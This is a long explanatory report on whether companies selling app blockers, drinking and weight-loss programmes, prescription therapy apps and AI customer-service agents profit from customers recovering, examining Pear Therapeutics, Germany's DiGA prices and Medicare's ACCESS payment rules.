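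People who underestimate how tempting their phones will be also undervalue an app that blocks them. They underestimate both how long they will overuse the phone and how much each minute will harm them, so someone who recognises a share p of the temptation expects only p² of the benefit. Leaving habits aside, the participants without limits overused the apps by about 22 minutes a day and failed to foresee 6 of those minutes. They recognised about 72% of the temptation, so by this reasoning they would have valued a blocker at only about half its worth (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

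Overconfidence can also sell subscriptions, as it did at the gyms DellaVigna and Malmendier studied. A company can therefore fail to attract many of the people who most need a blocker and still collect money from subscribers who have switched it off.

It is also hard to get the level of strictness right. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review in which strong lockouts worked better than notifications, though rigid restrictions often frustrated users. Apple's and Google's limits are easy to override, which leaves room for companies to charge for stricter ones. Allcott and colleagues suggest a short delay as a compromise, because the temptation may pass while the user waits.

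### Does one sec work?

When a user tries to open an app such as Instagram, the app one sec shows a breathing exercise, for six seconds by default, and then asks whether she still wants to continue. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen (2023), in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec*, followed 280 users for six weeks. On average, people chose not to continue 36% of the times that one sec interrupted them. By the end, they were also trying to open the apps 37% less often than in the first week. Together, the two effects cut actual openings by 57%.

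Frederik Riedel, one of the researchers, founded one sec. The study compared users with their own earlier behaviour, not with people who didn't use the app, so some of them might have cut down anyway. It also counted how often they opened apps, whereas a RevenueCat interview with Riedel presents the 57% as a fall in screen time. Someone who opens Instagram half as often may stay longer each time.

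*A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues, 2024), which Riedel also co-wrote, analysed records from 1,039 existing users, covering 13.4 weeks on average. Over time, people tried to open the blocked apps less often and abandoned a smaller share of those attempts. Most of the drop in attempts came early. Some explained that they now opened an app only when they had a reason to. One had got used to waiting and found that it stopped him less.

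Users who make fewer attempts to open Instagram also see one sec less often, so its usage falls when it works. But they may still need to keep it installed. About 27% of users took at least one break from one sec of two days or more, and their use of the blocked apps seemed to rise during breaks. Haliburton and colleagues recruited people through a banner inside one sec, which excluded anyone who had deleted it, whether because it had helped or because it hadn't.

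### The business of blocking apps

Several companies have found paying customers.

| Product | Main price | Size, according to the company | Evidence offered that it reduces phone use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opal | $99.99 a year or $19.99 a month | Over 1 million daily users, $10 million in yearly revenue | Change from users' own estimates of their earlier use |
| Freedom | $39.99 a year or $99.50 once | 4.5 million users | A two-week university study |
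| one sec | Free for one blocked app, paid for more | A team of 18, no outside investors | The studies with Riedel |
| Brick | About $60 once | 500,000 active users, revenue in "multiple eight figures" | Customers' accounts |

RevenueCat, which sells subscription software to app makers, reports in *Why dropping conversion to 9% was the right move* that Opal had $5 million in yearly revenue when it charged nearly everyone. Opal then made its basic features free. The share of downloads that led to a purchase fell from 20% to 9%, but revenue doubled. If prices and renewals stayed about the same, downloads must have more than quadrupled. Much of this growth comes from students who use Opal for free and recommend it.

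Brick is a small device that locks selected apps on a phone until the owner walks back to it and taps it with the phone. *These Founders Built a $60 Device That Solves Phone Addiction* (Bier, 2026) reports the company's figure of half a million devices sold. At $60 each, that comes to $30 million, which fits the company's revenue claim if the claim covers every year since launch. The price includes the companion app for life, so Brick earns nothing more from a customer who keeps struggling, but it has to find new buyers every year. A cheaper rival, Bloom, had sold more than 60,000 cards at $39 each, according to its founder in *Analog-obsessed Gen Zers are buying $40 app blockers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

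Riedel found buyers for one sec through Instagram ads, which at one stage were doubling the app's revenue every month because people who scroll too much saw them while scrolling. This gives blockers a cheap way to reach customers, but it also means that a company helping people use Instagram less pays Instagram's owner for advertising.

These apps sell well, but the evidence that they help is weaker. Opal (2026) claims to have saved its users over 500 million hours. It asks new users how long they spend on their phones, then measures how their screen time changes. If a new user guesses six hours a day when the true figure is five, Opal could count an hour a day as saved even if the user's habits stay the same. Freedom has better evidence. Its website, *Block apps. Be free*, cites a study by Castelo and colleagues in which people used Freedom to block mobile internet for two weeks. Their daily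 screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161, and their attention and well-being improved. However, most customers block a few apps rather than their phone's entire internet connection, so they should expect smaller benefits.

All four companies sell products that help people cut down on something other than the product itself, and at least two of them, one sec and Freedom, have some evidence that their products work. None has shown that its customers can later manage without the product.

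### Paying to drink less

The app Reframe is closer to a treatment that ends. Its core programme for cutting down on alcohol lasts 160 days, according to AppFollow's *Reframe* page. The App Store's *Reframe* listing gives a basic price of $13.99 a month or $79.99 a year, with more expensive plans available. Covering the programme takes six monthly payments, or $83.94, so the yearly plan is cheaper even for someone who finishes on time and leaves.

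Under the yearly plan, Reframe has no reason to slow customers down during the 160-day programme, because they have already paid. But the plan runs for another 205 days, and if it then renews, a customer who has finished the programme pays for a second year. She may want to, since Reframe also offers meetings and a forum. If the plan ended with the programme, she would have to decide whether to keep paying.

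Investors seem to have expected customers to pay for more than one programme. Fortune (2022) reported that Reframe had about 100,000 paying subscribers when a funding round valued it at $100 million. That is $1,000 per subscriber, or more than 12 years of payments at today's basic yearly price. The investors must have been counting on rapid growth, long subscriptions or both.

Prescribed addiction treatments such as reSET had to go through clinical trials, but anyone can sell a consumer app without one. Reframe has published its own analysis of who among 222,000 users completes Dry January, a month without alcohol. Hypepotamus describes how Reframe searched its records for the strongest predictors of success. Such records can show a link between frequent check-ins and less drinking, but not that checking in helped, because people who are managing well may be more willing to report it.

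Sober Sidekick, an app for people in recovery, gave up its first source of income because its founder, Chris Thompson, thought that source conflicted with users' interests. Fortune (2024) reported that the app had since reached half a million downloads and adopted a new business model. This shows that such an app can find users without its original income, but downloads don't measure revenue.

### WeightWatchers and income from relapse

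WeightWatchers has sold help with losing weight since 1963. In the early 2000s it told investors that its members had enrolled four times on average. If every member had lost the weight for good the first time, the company would have sold them a quarter as many enrolments.

WeightWatchers didn't necessarily cause the relapses, since people regain weight after most diets, and a member who returns may reasonably think the programme helped before. The company traditionally let members who reached their goal weight attend free for as long as they stayed close to it. This gave members a reason to keep the weight off, but the company earned money from them again only if they regained weight.

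New drugs then offered former members an alternative to enrolling a fifth time. In the STEP 1 trial, people who took semaglutide, sold for weight loss as Wegovy, lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks. A follow-up found that they regained two thirds of the loss within a year of stopping. The drugs have therefore replaced income from relapse with income from preventing it, which lasts as long as the patient keeps taking them. Many patients would endorse relying on the drugs, as they would with blood-pressure pills. However, much of the money goes to the drug's maker.

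In 2023 WeightWatchers tried to get a share of the market for weight-loss drugs by buying Sequence, an online clinic that prescribes them. In the first quarter of 2025 its revenue from clinical subscriptions rose 57% to $29.5 million, but its total revenue fell about 10% to $187 million. It filed for bankruptcy that May and emerged the next month with $1.15 billion less debt. The episode shows that income from repeat dieters is vulnerable to a treatment that works better. It doesn't prove that they are a poor source of income, because a company with less debt might have survived the same fall in sales without bankruptcy.

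### Streaks and reminders

Many of these apps borrow methods from the products they are meant to restrain. Opal rewards users with digital gemstones for reaching focus milestones, and its chief executive, Kenneth Schlenker, considers retention the only lasting protection against competitors. According to Unsobered, Reframe's paying subscribers must earn "coins" by completing tasks before they can open some courses.

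Freedom criticizes this approach in its advertising, arguing that an app that asks for daily check-ins has a conflict of interest and that a streak merely gives people a different number to check. Its own product takes a few minutes to set up and is built for "being forgotten". Freedom competes with Opal, so it has an interest in making this argument. It also has a conflict of interest, because people who forget about the app may forget to cancel their subscriptions, although its $99.50 lifetime plan avoids this problem.

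Daily contact may still help people who are struggling. One sec's website lists a field experiment on streaks as still in progress, and its results could show whether highlighting streaks changes how much people use social media. Researchers often treat lost users as a problem to solve. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompting passive users to change their settings made them interact more with the tool afterwards. More interaction is good for people whose settings have stopped working, but some passive users may have broken the habit.

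Gloria Mark, who studies attention at the University of California, Irvine, argues that people who leave self-discipline to a device never learn to pay attention on their own. In *This Extremely Cute Bean Wants to Help You Stop Doomscrolling* (2025), she says she would rather people used such apps to wean themselves off them. A randomised trial of another screen-time app, Wellspent, gives her concern some support. According to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, users spent less time on their most problematic apps, but their self-efficacy, or confidence that they could control their own behaviour, did not improve significantly.

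The timing of reminders may be the best clue to their purpose. If the company behind an app for drinking less wants its customers to recover, it should remind them often at first, especially before difficult evenings, and less often as they improve. If it mainly wants them to renew their subscriptions, it has most reason to send reminders when they stop opening the app, whether they have started drinking again or no longer think about drinking.

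## Why have prescription treatment apps struggled to earn a living?

The makers of blockers and drinking apps depend on customers who often underestimate their own problem. With a prescription app, a doctor prescribes the treatment and an insurer pays for it, usually after the company has convinced a regulator that it works. The industry calls these products *digital therapeutics*, meaning software that delivers a treatment itself. Many offer a course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to change habits of thought and behaviour.

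An insurer has good reason to buy a treatment that ends, because it also pays for the illness, but it can lose part of the saving when patients change insurers. Suppose a patient with an addiction costs her insurer $500 a month more than she would if she recovered. If a $1,200 course on an app keeps one patient in five well for a year, the insurer saves as much as it spends, and it has no reason to want a longer course than patients need. If patients change insurers after six months, half of that saving goes to the next insurer.

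### The American route to payment

An American company first needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Pear Therapeutics’ Failure*, a Stanford business school case study (Tai, Goh and colleagues, 2023), describes two main routes. A company can show that its app closely resembles one the FDA has already reviewed, or it can take the slower "De Novo" route for new treatments and prove a benefit in clinical studies.

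Neither route obliges anyone to pay. Medicare (the federal programme mainly for people over 65), the state Medicaid programmes for people on low incomes, and private insurers each decide whether to cover an app. Private insurers often wait for Medicare to decide first. After a doctor prescribes an app, the patient still has to get access to it, install it and start the course, and the company has to get the insurer to pay.

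### Pear Therapeutics

Pear Therapeutics, founded in 2013, went further with prescription treatment apps than any other company. Its first product, reSET, was a 12-week course for people addicted to alcohol, cocaine, cannabis or stimulants. The FDA authorised it in 2017, and Pear began selling it in 2018. The company added reSET-O, for opioid addiction, in 2019 and Somryst, a nine-week course for insomnia, in 2020.

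Campbell and colleagues published the main evidence for reSET in 2014, from a trial of an earlier desktop version. Ten clinics randomly assigned 507 people to 12 weeks of either the usual counselling or a programme in which software replaced about two hours of counselling a week. The software had 62 lessons, and patients could win prizes for completing them and for staying abstinent. The FDA considered the 399 participants whose main problem was not opioids. In the last four weeks, 40.3% of those given the software were abstinent, compared with 17.6% of the others.

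That is a large difference, but the trial could not separate the effects of the lessons and the prizes, and patients knew which treatment they were getting. Three and six months after treatment, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The trial is therefore evidence that reSET helps patients while they use it, but gives little reason to think that they could stop using it and stay well.

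Pear's revenue tripled to $12.7 million in 2022, mostly from contracts with state Medicaid programmes. The company spent $48 million on research that year and $79.6 million on sales and administration. Its operating loss was $123.4 million, though gains unrelated to its operations reduced its net loss to $75.5 million. Pear laid off staff in July and November, and its annual report showed $43 million in cash, enough for about two more quarters. In April 2023 it filed for bankruptcy and stopped operating.

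Investors had put more than $440 million into Pear, but its products and patents sold for about $6 million at auction in May. Nox Health, a sleep-medicine company, paid $3.9 million for Somryst, and another buyer paid about $2 million for the two addiction apps, reSET and reSET-O. PursueCare, an online addiction clinic, later acquired the addiction apps and brought them back as part of its treatment. The clinic earns money from treating patients, so the apps no longer have to support a company by themselves.

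### Why Pear ran out of money

Pear's chief executive, Corey McCann, blamed insurers, saying they could refuse to pay for treatments that were necessary, effective and cost-saving. Pear's figures partly support him. Doctors wrote more than 45,000 prescriptions for its apps in 2022. Patients filled about half of them, and Pear received payment for about two fifths of those. It therefore earned money on only about one prescription in five, roughly $1,100 for each one paid.

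But even if insurers had paid for all 45,000, Pear would have earned only about $50 million, well under half of what it spent on research, sales and administration. It employed an average of 267 people that year and was developing treatments for many other conditions. Drug companies also spend heavily before a product earns anything, but unlike Pear, they can usually expect insurers to cover a drug once it is approved.

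Given the evidence, insurers had some reason to refuse to cover prescription treatment apps. According to Tai and colleagues, insurers wanted studies comparing the apps with other mental health care, as well as proof that the apps would save money. In 2020 the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an independent American body that assesses treatments, rated the evidence for reSET-O insufficient. A schizophrenia app that Pear developed with the drug company Novartis did no better than a placebo app in a trial of 112 people.

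Getting patients started was a separate problem, since half of the prescriptions went unfilled before any insurer could refuse to pay. These figures suggest that poor coverage and unfilled prescriptions kept revenue low, while heavy spending left Pear little time to fix either. The company failed because it could not get paid for enough first courses of treatment. Since it charged by the course, its failure does not show that curing patients was bad for business.

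### Akili and Woebot

Akili also had FDA authorisation, for EndeavorRx, a video game that treats children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Prescriptions brought in very little, and the company's 2022 revenue was about $0.3 million. In June 2023 it launched a version that adults could buy without a prescription, at prices from $24.99 to $129.99, and that September it gave up on prescriptions. Selling directly to users avoided the insurers but put Akili in competition with cheap and free apps. Virtual Therapeutics, a maker of virtual-reality games for mental health, bought Akili in 2024 for about $34 million, compared with the roughly $1 billion at which investors had valued it two years earlier.

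Woebot, a chatbot that guided users through CBT exercises, never obtained FDA authorisation as a treatment. About 1.5 million people had used it when the company shut it down in June 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost of seeking authorisation and the lack of a clear FDA route for products built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. General-purpose assistants, meanwhile, could talk to people about low moods without authorisation because their makers did not sell them as treatments.

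### Medicare's billing codes

Since January 2025, Medicare has had billing codes for digital mental health treatment. A clinician who supplies an FDA-cleared app as part of a treatment plan can bill once for each course, and each month for time spent reviewing the patient's progress. In 2026 Medicare extended the codes to apps for ADHD.

The codes remove some of the obstacles Pear faced by paying clinicians for their work and giving them a standard way to bill for the app. But Medicare lets its regional contractors set the app's price, so a clinician may have to buy it before knowing how much Medicare will reimburse. The codes also don't reward quick recovery. The app's maker earns the same however long a patient takes to recover, and the clinician can bill for more months of supervision if recovery is slow. The codes pay for treatment delivered, whereas Medicare's ACCESS programme ties payment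 to results.

### Germany's apps on prescription

German law removed the obstacle that McCann complained about. Since 2020, public health insurers, which cover about nine in ten Germans, have had to pay for any app on an official list of *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (digital health applications, or DiGA). A federal agency, the BfArM, normally decides within three months whether to list an app. The company has to show that the app improves patients' health or makes their illness easier to manage. An app in one of the lower risk classes can join the list for a trial period without this proof, and insurers pay for it while the company runs its study.

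A doctor or psychotherapist prescribes the app, or the patient applies to the insurer with evidence of a diagnosis. The insurer then sends an activation code, and the company can bill as soon as the patient enters it. Patients have used 82% of the codes, a much higher rate than Pear's.

GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, reported that patients had activated apps about 1.6 million times by the end of 2025, at a cost of €401 million. In 2025, activations rose 63% to about 695,000. Guaranteed coverage creates a market, but many companies still can't earn a living in it. Of the 74 apps ever listed, 16 had come off the list without proving a benefit, and nine companies had declared insolvency.

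Germany's pricing rules contribute to the insolvencies. A company chooses its own price for the first year, and a negotiated price applies from the thirteenth month. But negotiations can't start until the trial period ends, which takes 20 months on average. The company keeps charging its own price in the meantime and later has to repay the difference.

Suppose 5,000 patients activate an app between the thirteenth and twentieth months at €552, the average list price of apps that now have a negotiated price. If the company then accepts the average negotiated price of €227, it owes insurers €1.6 million. If the app fails its trial, the company generally has to repay everything it received for those months, about €2.8 million. The migraine app sinCephalea stayed on the list for more than three years at €690, partly because of a court order. Its maker entered insolvency proceedings in February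 2025, facing possible repayments of more than €10 million.

### What the negotiated prices reward

Across all 74 apps, the average list price is €544. The negotiated prices are not only much lower but also remarkably similar.

| App | Condition | Highest list price | Negotiated price for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| levidex | Multiple sclerosis | €2,077 | €248 |
| somnio | Insomnia | €464 | €225 |
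| Oviva Direkt | Obesity | €445 | €221 |
| deprexis | Depression | €298 | €228 |
| Kalmeda | Tinnitus | €204 | €189 |

The list price for levidex covered a one-off licence, while the other list prices covered 90 days. All 40 negotiated prices for apps still on the list are between €185 and €260, although the apps treat very different conditions. As GKV-Spitzenverband points out, the listing process establishes whether an app has a benefit, but not how large it is. A company that makes its treatment much more effective can therefore expect to earn little more per patient. In the customer-value formula, a higher price was one of the main ways to recover the cost of improving a treatment.

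The insurers consider the list prices far too high and want negotiated prices to apply from the first day. BVMed, the German medical technology association, replies that the law deliberately gave new products a fast and fair start. It says rising requirements for data protection and security add to development costs, and busy clinics make it hard to complete a study within a year. It also wants insurers to count what the apps may save them in physiotherapy, doctors' appointments and sick leave.

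BVMed is right that simple averages mislead because they ignore how many patients use each app. Spending per activation is about €257, much closer to the negotiated average than to the list price. Total spending on the apps is also tiny compared with the more than €300 billion that public insurers spend each year. But the argument about savings needs evidence for each app, and insurers have already paid about €7.5 million in non-refundable first-year fees for apps that came off the list.

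### Paying for 90 days at a time

Most prescriptions last 90 days, and the insurer pays the full price on activation. As with Gilead's cures, the company earns nothing extra from a slow recovery during that time, but it also keeps the full payment if the patient gives up.

The incentive changes near the end of the course, because a second prescription brings in another €227. A company whose patients need 180 days earns twice as much per patient as one whose patients recover in 90. Only 17% of patients get a repeat prescription. If each of them had exactly one, repeats would add about €39 to the average income per patient. The other 83% stop after one course, but the billing data doesn't show how many had recovered.

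Oviva's obesity app accounted for 44% of all activations in 2025, and one in four of its patients is using it on a repeat prescription (Oviva, 2026). Obesity usually lasts for years, so many of these patients may have good reason to continue. The insurers are suspicious of repeat prescriptions because some companies repeatedly remind patients about them and help patients get one. BVMed objects that billing data can't show whether a repeat was medically necessary, and questions whether all doctors know that repeats are possible.

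The German system has an advantage over a monthly subscription because app prescriptions do not renew automatically. If a patient forgets about the app, the insurer pays nothing after the first course. A doctor or the insurer also has to approve a second course.

Most patients have only one course, so companies gain more from finding new patients than from keeping old ones. In Germany they can advertise to the public, which makers of prescription drugs can't do. Some work with online doctors who certify a patient's diagnosis after a short questionnaire and a video call. The insurers complain that this bypasses the patient's own doctor. Companies can also offer existing patients another product. In January 2026, Oviva added an app for high blood pressure, which is common among people with obesity.

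### A success measure that counts minutes

German lawmakers have tried to make companies care what happens after a patient activates an app. Since January 2026, at least 20% of the payment for each app has had to depend on its performance, according to the law firm Covington (2026). At the average negotiated price, that is about €45 per prescription. Under rules that took effect in February, makers of permanently listed apps must report how often and for how many minutes a week patients use the app, and how many stop early. They must also ask patients how satisfied they are and how their health has changed. The first reports are due in April 2027.

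The German health ministry's October 2025 draft of the rules, *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung*, shows how such a measure can go wrong. Anyone on a 90-day course who did not open the app for three weeks counted as having dropped out, even if she later came back. The draft recorded patients who used the app for the whole period under the heading "Erfolg der Nutzung", or success of use.

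Under the draft's definition of dropout, a more effective app could earn less. For example, two insomnia apps might each have 1,000 patients. With the first, 500 patients are sleeping well after six weeks and stop opening the app, 200 give up and 300 continue to the end. With the second, 200 give up and 800 continue to the end, but only 200 of those 800 sleep any better. The dropout rate would be 70% for the first app and 20% for the second. If the performance-based 20% of the price depended entirely on completion, the first company would receive about €195 per patient and the second about €218. The less effective app would probably bring in more repeat prescriptions too.

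Asking patients about their health should correct this, but the draft put that question inside the app during the last week of the course. A patient who recovered in week six and deleted the app would never see it. The draft also scheduled the first reports on health and satisfaction for April 2028, a year after the first reports on use, so price negotiators would at first have no figures on whether patients got better. Even the later reports would have no comparison group, so they couldn't separate the app's effect from the improvement some patients would have made without it.

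Apps that treat patients quickly may be penalized, but not necessarily, because the ministry let insurers and companies negotiate how much weight each measure gets. They could base the whole performance-based share on health. The draft also had companies state how much use they recommend and for how long, so that readers could compare actual use with the intended course. Usage figures can still be useful, since an app that most patients abandon in the first week is unlikely to be helping them.

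Insurers and companies disagree about prices, but both dislike the new system. GKV-Spitzenverband says both sides consider it too bureaucratic and expect it to teach them nothing and restrict their freedom to negotiate. It adds that performance-based prices became compulsory more than a year before the first data were due. BVMed agrees with this criticism. VDGH (2026), an association of diagnostics companies, asked in June for the law to drop both the 20% rule and the success measure, arguing that voluntary surveys produce distorted data.

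The complaint about voluntary surveys is sound, especially if most of the patients who answer are still using the app. The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker if, as the ministry estimates, reporting will cost the whole industry €183,000 to set up and about €57,000 a year after that. Until March 2024 the law let the two sides negotiate performance-based prices but didn't require them, and they never agreed on one.

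## Can payment for results replace payment for use?

Helping customers leave benefits a company only if it earns enough from each success. The most direct way to arrange this is to charge the payer for each success, and the payer then has to decide what counts as one.

### What a results contract has to settle

Suppose an employer offers an app company $300 for each employee who stops smoking. They first have to agree on what counts as stopping, since a week without cigarettes is much easier than a year. They also need a baseline of how much each employee smoked, or the company could collect $300 for someone who smoked only at parties. Finally, they have to choose who measures the result. If the company asks people whether they still smoke, it has a reason to accept doubtful answers, whereas a breath test at a clinic is harder to cheat.

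The timing matters because many people who quit start again within months. The share of the payment that depends on results matters too. A company that gets $250 when somebody enrols and $50 when she quits will behave much like one that sells enrolments, while a company that is paid only at the end may run out of cash before then. The contract also has to cover what happens after success. A monthly fee for ex-smokers gives the company a reason to keep them in the app, but if all payment stops once they pass the test, the company has no financial reason to help them avoid a relapse.

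### How Medicare's ACCESS programme pays

On July 5, 2026, Medicare began ACCESS, a ten-year experiment in which companies treat chronic conditions using apps, connected devices and remote clinicians. The companies earn full payment only if enough of their patients improve. *Improving ACCESS to Technology-Supported Care with Outcome-Aligned Payments* (Sutton and Shiff, 2025) makes the case for the experiment on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. The paper argues that paying for activities can limit innovation and raise costs, while paying for results leaves companies free to use whatever works.

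The programme opened with two tracks for heart, kidney and metabolic conditions, one for chronic pain, and one for depression and anxiety, which CMS calls the behavioural health track. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* and its later *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) set out the main terms of the behavioural health track. *CMS ACCESS Model Update*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives the deadline for the baseline.

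| Term | Depression and anxiety track |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Patients who start with a score of 10 or more must improve by 5 points for depression or 4 for anxiety; the rest must stay below 10 |
| Baseline | Questionnaire scores, due within 60 days of enrolment |
| Who measures | The company collects the patient's answers, and CMS can audit them |
| When | At the end of 12 months |
| Share at risk | Half |
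| After success | Optional further years at half the rate |

The annual rate is $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in later years. CMS pays half in monthly instalments over the first six months and withholds the other half until it has assessed the full year. A company gets the full amount if at least 50% of its patients meet all their targets. If fewer do, CMS divides the success rate by 50% and pays that share of the full amount, but never less than half.

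For a company with 1,000 first-year patients, leaving other deductions aside, the rule works out as follows.

| Patients who meet their targets | Share of full payment | Company receives | Payment per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100% | $180,000 | $225 |
| 500 | 100% | $180,000 | $360 |
| 400 | 80% | $144,000 | $360 |
| 200 | 50% (40% without the floor) | $90,000 | $450 |

Each additional success between 250 and 500 is worth $360 to the company, twice the annual fee, but additional successes outside that range are worth nothing. A company with a 30% success rate therefore has a strong reason to improve, while one with a 60% rate could cut its costs and let the rate fall. A company stuck at 15% would have to improve a lot before it earned any more, so spending as little as possible might be more profitable.

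CMS has partial answers to this. It can expel companies that perform badly, and it plans to publish each company's results, adjusted for how ill its patients were. The 50% threshold applies until the end of 2027, and CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* says it will rise with each year of participation.

### Ending the need or managing it cheaply

A patient who recovers in the third month stays enrolled for all 12, and only her score at the end counts. This gives the company a reason to prevent a relapse, which an up-front payment wouldn't. It also makes a quick recovery profitable, because the fee stays the same and a patient who is well needs less help.

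The company still can't leave her alone. With each monthly bill, it attests that it is actively providing care, including engagement and monitoring. A missing final score also appears to count as a failure, because CMS excludes from the calculation only patients who move away or become ineligible. Somebody who recovers in March and deletes the app could lower the company's success rate, much as she would have under Germany's draft rules. But ACCESS doesn't pay by the minute, and a company could keep track of her with an occasional questionnaire.

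After the first year, the company needs the patient's consent to continue and has to document that treatment is still necessary. If she no longer needs help, it earns nothing more from her. If she stays for four more years and the company keeps meeting its targets, it earns another $360, or $90 a year. Suppose automated check-ins cost $30 a year, so the company makes $60 a year by keeping her. If a therapist treats her instead, at $150 a year, the company loses $60 a year and has a reason to discharge her. The halved rate therefore encourages companies that use cheap software to keep patients, and companies that provide more expensive care to discharge them.

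The targets do, however, give a company that expects to keep its patients some reason to get them properly well early on. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and a patient who goes from 20 to 15 in the first year counts as a success despite still having serious symptoms. To count as a success again in the second year, she would have to reach 10. If the company had got her down to 6 in the first year, she would only have to stay below 10.

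But if she is still at 15 and switches to another company, the new company gets the full $180, whereas the old one would have got $90. So patients who haven't recovered are worth more to a company that hasn't treated them before.

ACCESS can also lead companies to discourage patients from getting other help. CMS reduces a company's payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain services elsewhere for the same condition. For depression and anxiety, these include a psychiatric evaluation and the prescription apps covered by Medicare's billing codes. The reduction can reach 25%, though CMS applies only the larger of this penalty and the one for poor results. The rule keeps Medicare from paying twice, but it gives a company a reason to reassure a patient who ought to see a psychiatrist.

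The chronic pain track came closest to paying for ending a patient's need for care. It originally had no follow-on payments, because its purpose was to resolve the pain within a year. In September 2026 CMS announced a longer payment period for these patients (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*). It also announced tracks for heart failure, lung disease, substance use and quitting tobacco, starting in spring 2027. The tobacco track should be a revealing test, because a person who has quit for good no longer needs help quitting.

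Together, the behavioural health terms pay companies to improve about half of their patients and then to manage them cheaply. That is better than paying for minutes or visits, but it doesn't reward companies when patients leave.

Some ACCESS money still pays for activity. A doctor who reviews a company's updates on a patient can bill about $30 a time, up to roughly $100 a year, whatever happens to the patient. *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (2026), from the pharmacists' association NCPA, advertises the same $100 to pharmacies for three patient engagements a year. This $100 is more than the company can earn in a follow-on year of treating depression.

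### The dispute over the rates

By April 2026, CMS had accepted more than 150 organisations, most of which had never served Medicare patients (CMS, 2026). Counts since the launch range from 160 accepted, in Payerchin's *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (2026), to nearly 200 participating, in O'Reilly's *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*. American Action Forum's *Medicare’s ACCESS Model Goes Live* puts the first group at more than 180. TechTarget's *CMS taps Verily, Noom, 150+ others to participate in ACCESS model* lists companies including Slingshot AI, Noom and WeightWatchers.

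Several of the largest digital health companies stayed out of Medicare's ACCESS model. Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model* names Omada Health, Sword Health and Hinge Health. Omada's president, Wei-Li Shao, supports paying for outcomes but says the rates don't cover the cost of good care. The best-paid ACCESS track offers $35 a month. In Fierce Healthcare's *Low pay rates for Medicare's ACCESS model will pressure digital health margins*, the lawyer Carrie Nixon points out that a medical practice can already bill more than $200 a month for monitoring and managing a chronically ill patient.

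Supporters think Medicare set the rates low on purpose. Brandon Ballinger, a co-founder of the heart-health company Empirical Health, thinks it chose rates that force companies to rely on software rather than staff. He told Fierce Healthcare that companies should stop whining and work out how to deliver care more efficiently.

Both sides may be right about their own costs. Medicare pays an ACCESS company $180 for 12 months of treating a patient's depression, while German insurers pay an average of €227 for 90 days of a prescription app. Medicare's rate works out to $15 a month, less than OpenAI charges for ChatGPT Plus. That could cover an AI coach and a few questionnaires, but hardly any time with a therapist. The strategy firm Capstone warned that companies could lose money, though it thought a large number of patients might make up for thin margins. That would work only if each new patient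 brings in more than she costs.

*Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services to Launch Landmark ACCESS Program* (Rebernik, 2026) quotes the consultant Robert Longyear, who expects "a lot of exits from the program". If the companies with the most clinicians leave, ACCESS will mostly test what cheap software can do.

Nobody yet knows how patients have fared. The first 12-month periods end in July 2027, and companies have up to 425 days after enrolment to submit final data, so data on the earliest patients may not arrive until September. In November 2026 CMS was still writing to patients to explain the programme. Private insurers covering 165 million Americans have already pledged, before seeing any results, to adopt similar payments.

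### AI agents sold by the resolved case

CMS compares its approach with the pricing of AI services, where low running costs make it less risky for sellers to go unpaid when the service fails. Customer service is the best-known example. In 2025 Intercom, which sells customer-service software, charged businesses 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. Its rival Zendesk charged $1.50 per resolution bought in advance and $2 otherwise. Salesforce had charged for activity instead when it launched its own agent, at $2 per conversation, resolved or not.

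The definition of "resolved" determines what the buyer is paying for. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. Zendesk waited until a conversation had been inactive for 72 hours, then had an AI model judge whether the agent had solved the problem. Under Intercom's definition, a customer who gives up in frustration counts the same as one who got an answer. Zendesk's check should catch some of these cases, but a transcript can't show whether a promised refund arrived.

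Suppose 600 out of 1,000 customers leave without asking for more help, 450 because the agent solved their problem and 150 because they gave up. If the seller charges 99 cents for each of the 600, it bills $594, or $1.32 per solved problem. It would bill nothing more for helping the 150 who gave up, but it would bill another $99 if it made a human harder to reach and 100 more customers gave up.

Buyers usually have a reason to object, because frustrated customers switch to competitors. But a buyer also saves money when a customer abandons a refund claim. Both companies in the contract may therefore gain if the customer, who is not a party to it, gives up.

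Paying per resolution also doesn't reward the seller for preventing problems. If a confusing invoice prompts 500 questions a month, answering them at $0.99 each earns the seller $495, and it loses that income when someone rewrites the invoice. The buyer wants fewer problems, so it needs to see what people are asking about. It could also survey a random sample of customers a week after they get an answer and refuse to pay for anyone who had to get in touch again by email or phone.

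### BloomTech's job placements

BloomTech, a coding school formerly called Lambda School, let students postpone paying tuition until they had a well-paid job. Under its typical agreement, graduates who earned at least $50,000 a year paid 17% of their income for two years, up to $30,000 in total. BloomTech told students that it made money only when they did.

In April 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that this was misleading. BloomTech had sold many of the agreements to investors, so it received money for students who hadn't found work yet. It advertised that between 71% and 86% of students found jobs, but gave investors figures closer to 50% and sometimes as low as 30%. Its chief executive, Austen Allred, had tweeted that one group achieved 100% placement, but that group had only one student. The bureau also found that the agreements were loans with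 an average finance charge of about $4,000, though BloomTech had said they weren't loans. The bureau barred the company from consumer lending and Allred from student lending for ten years.

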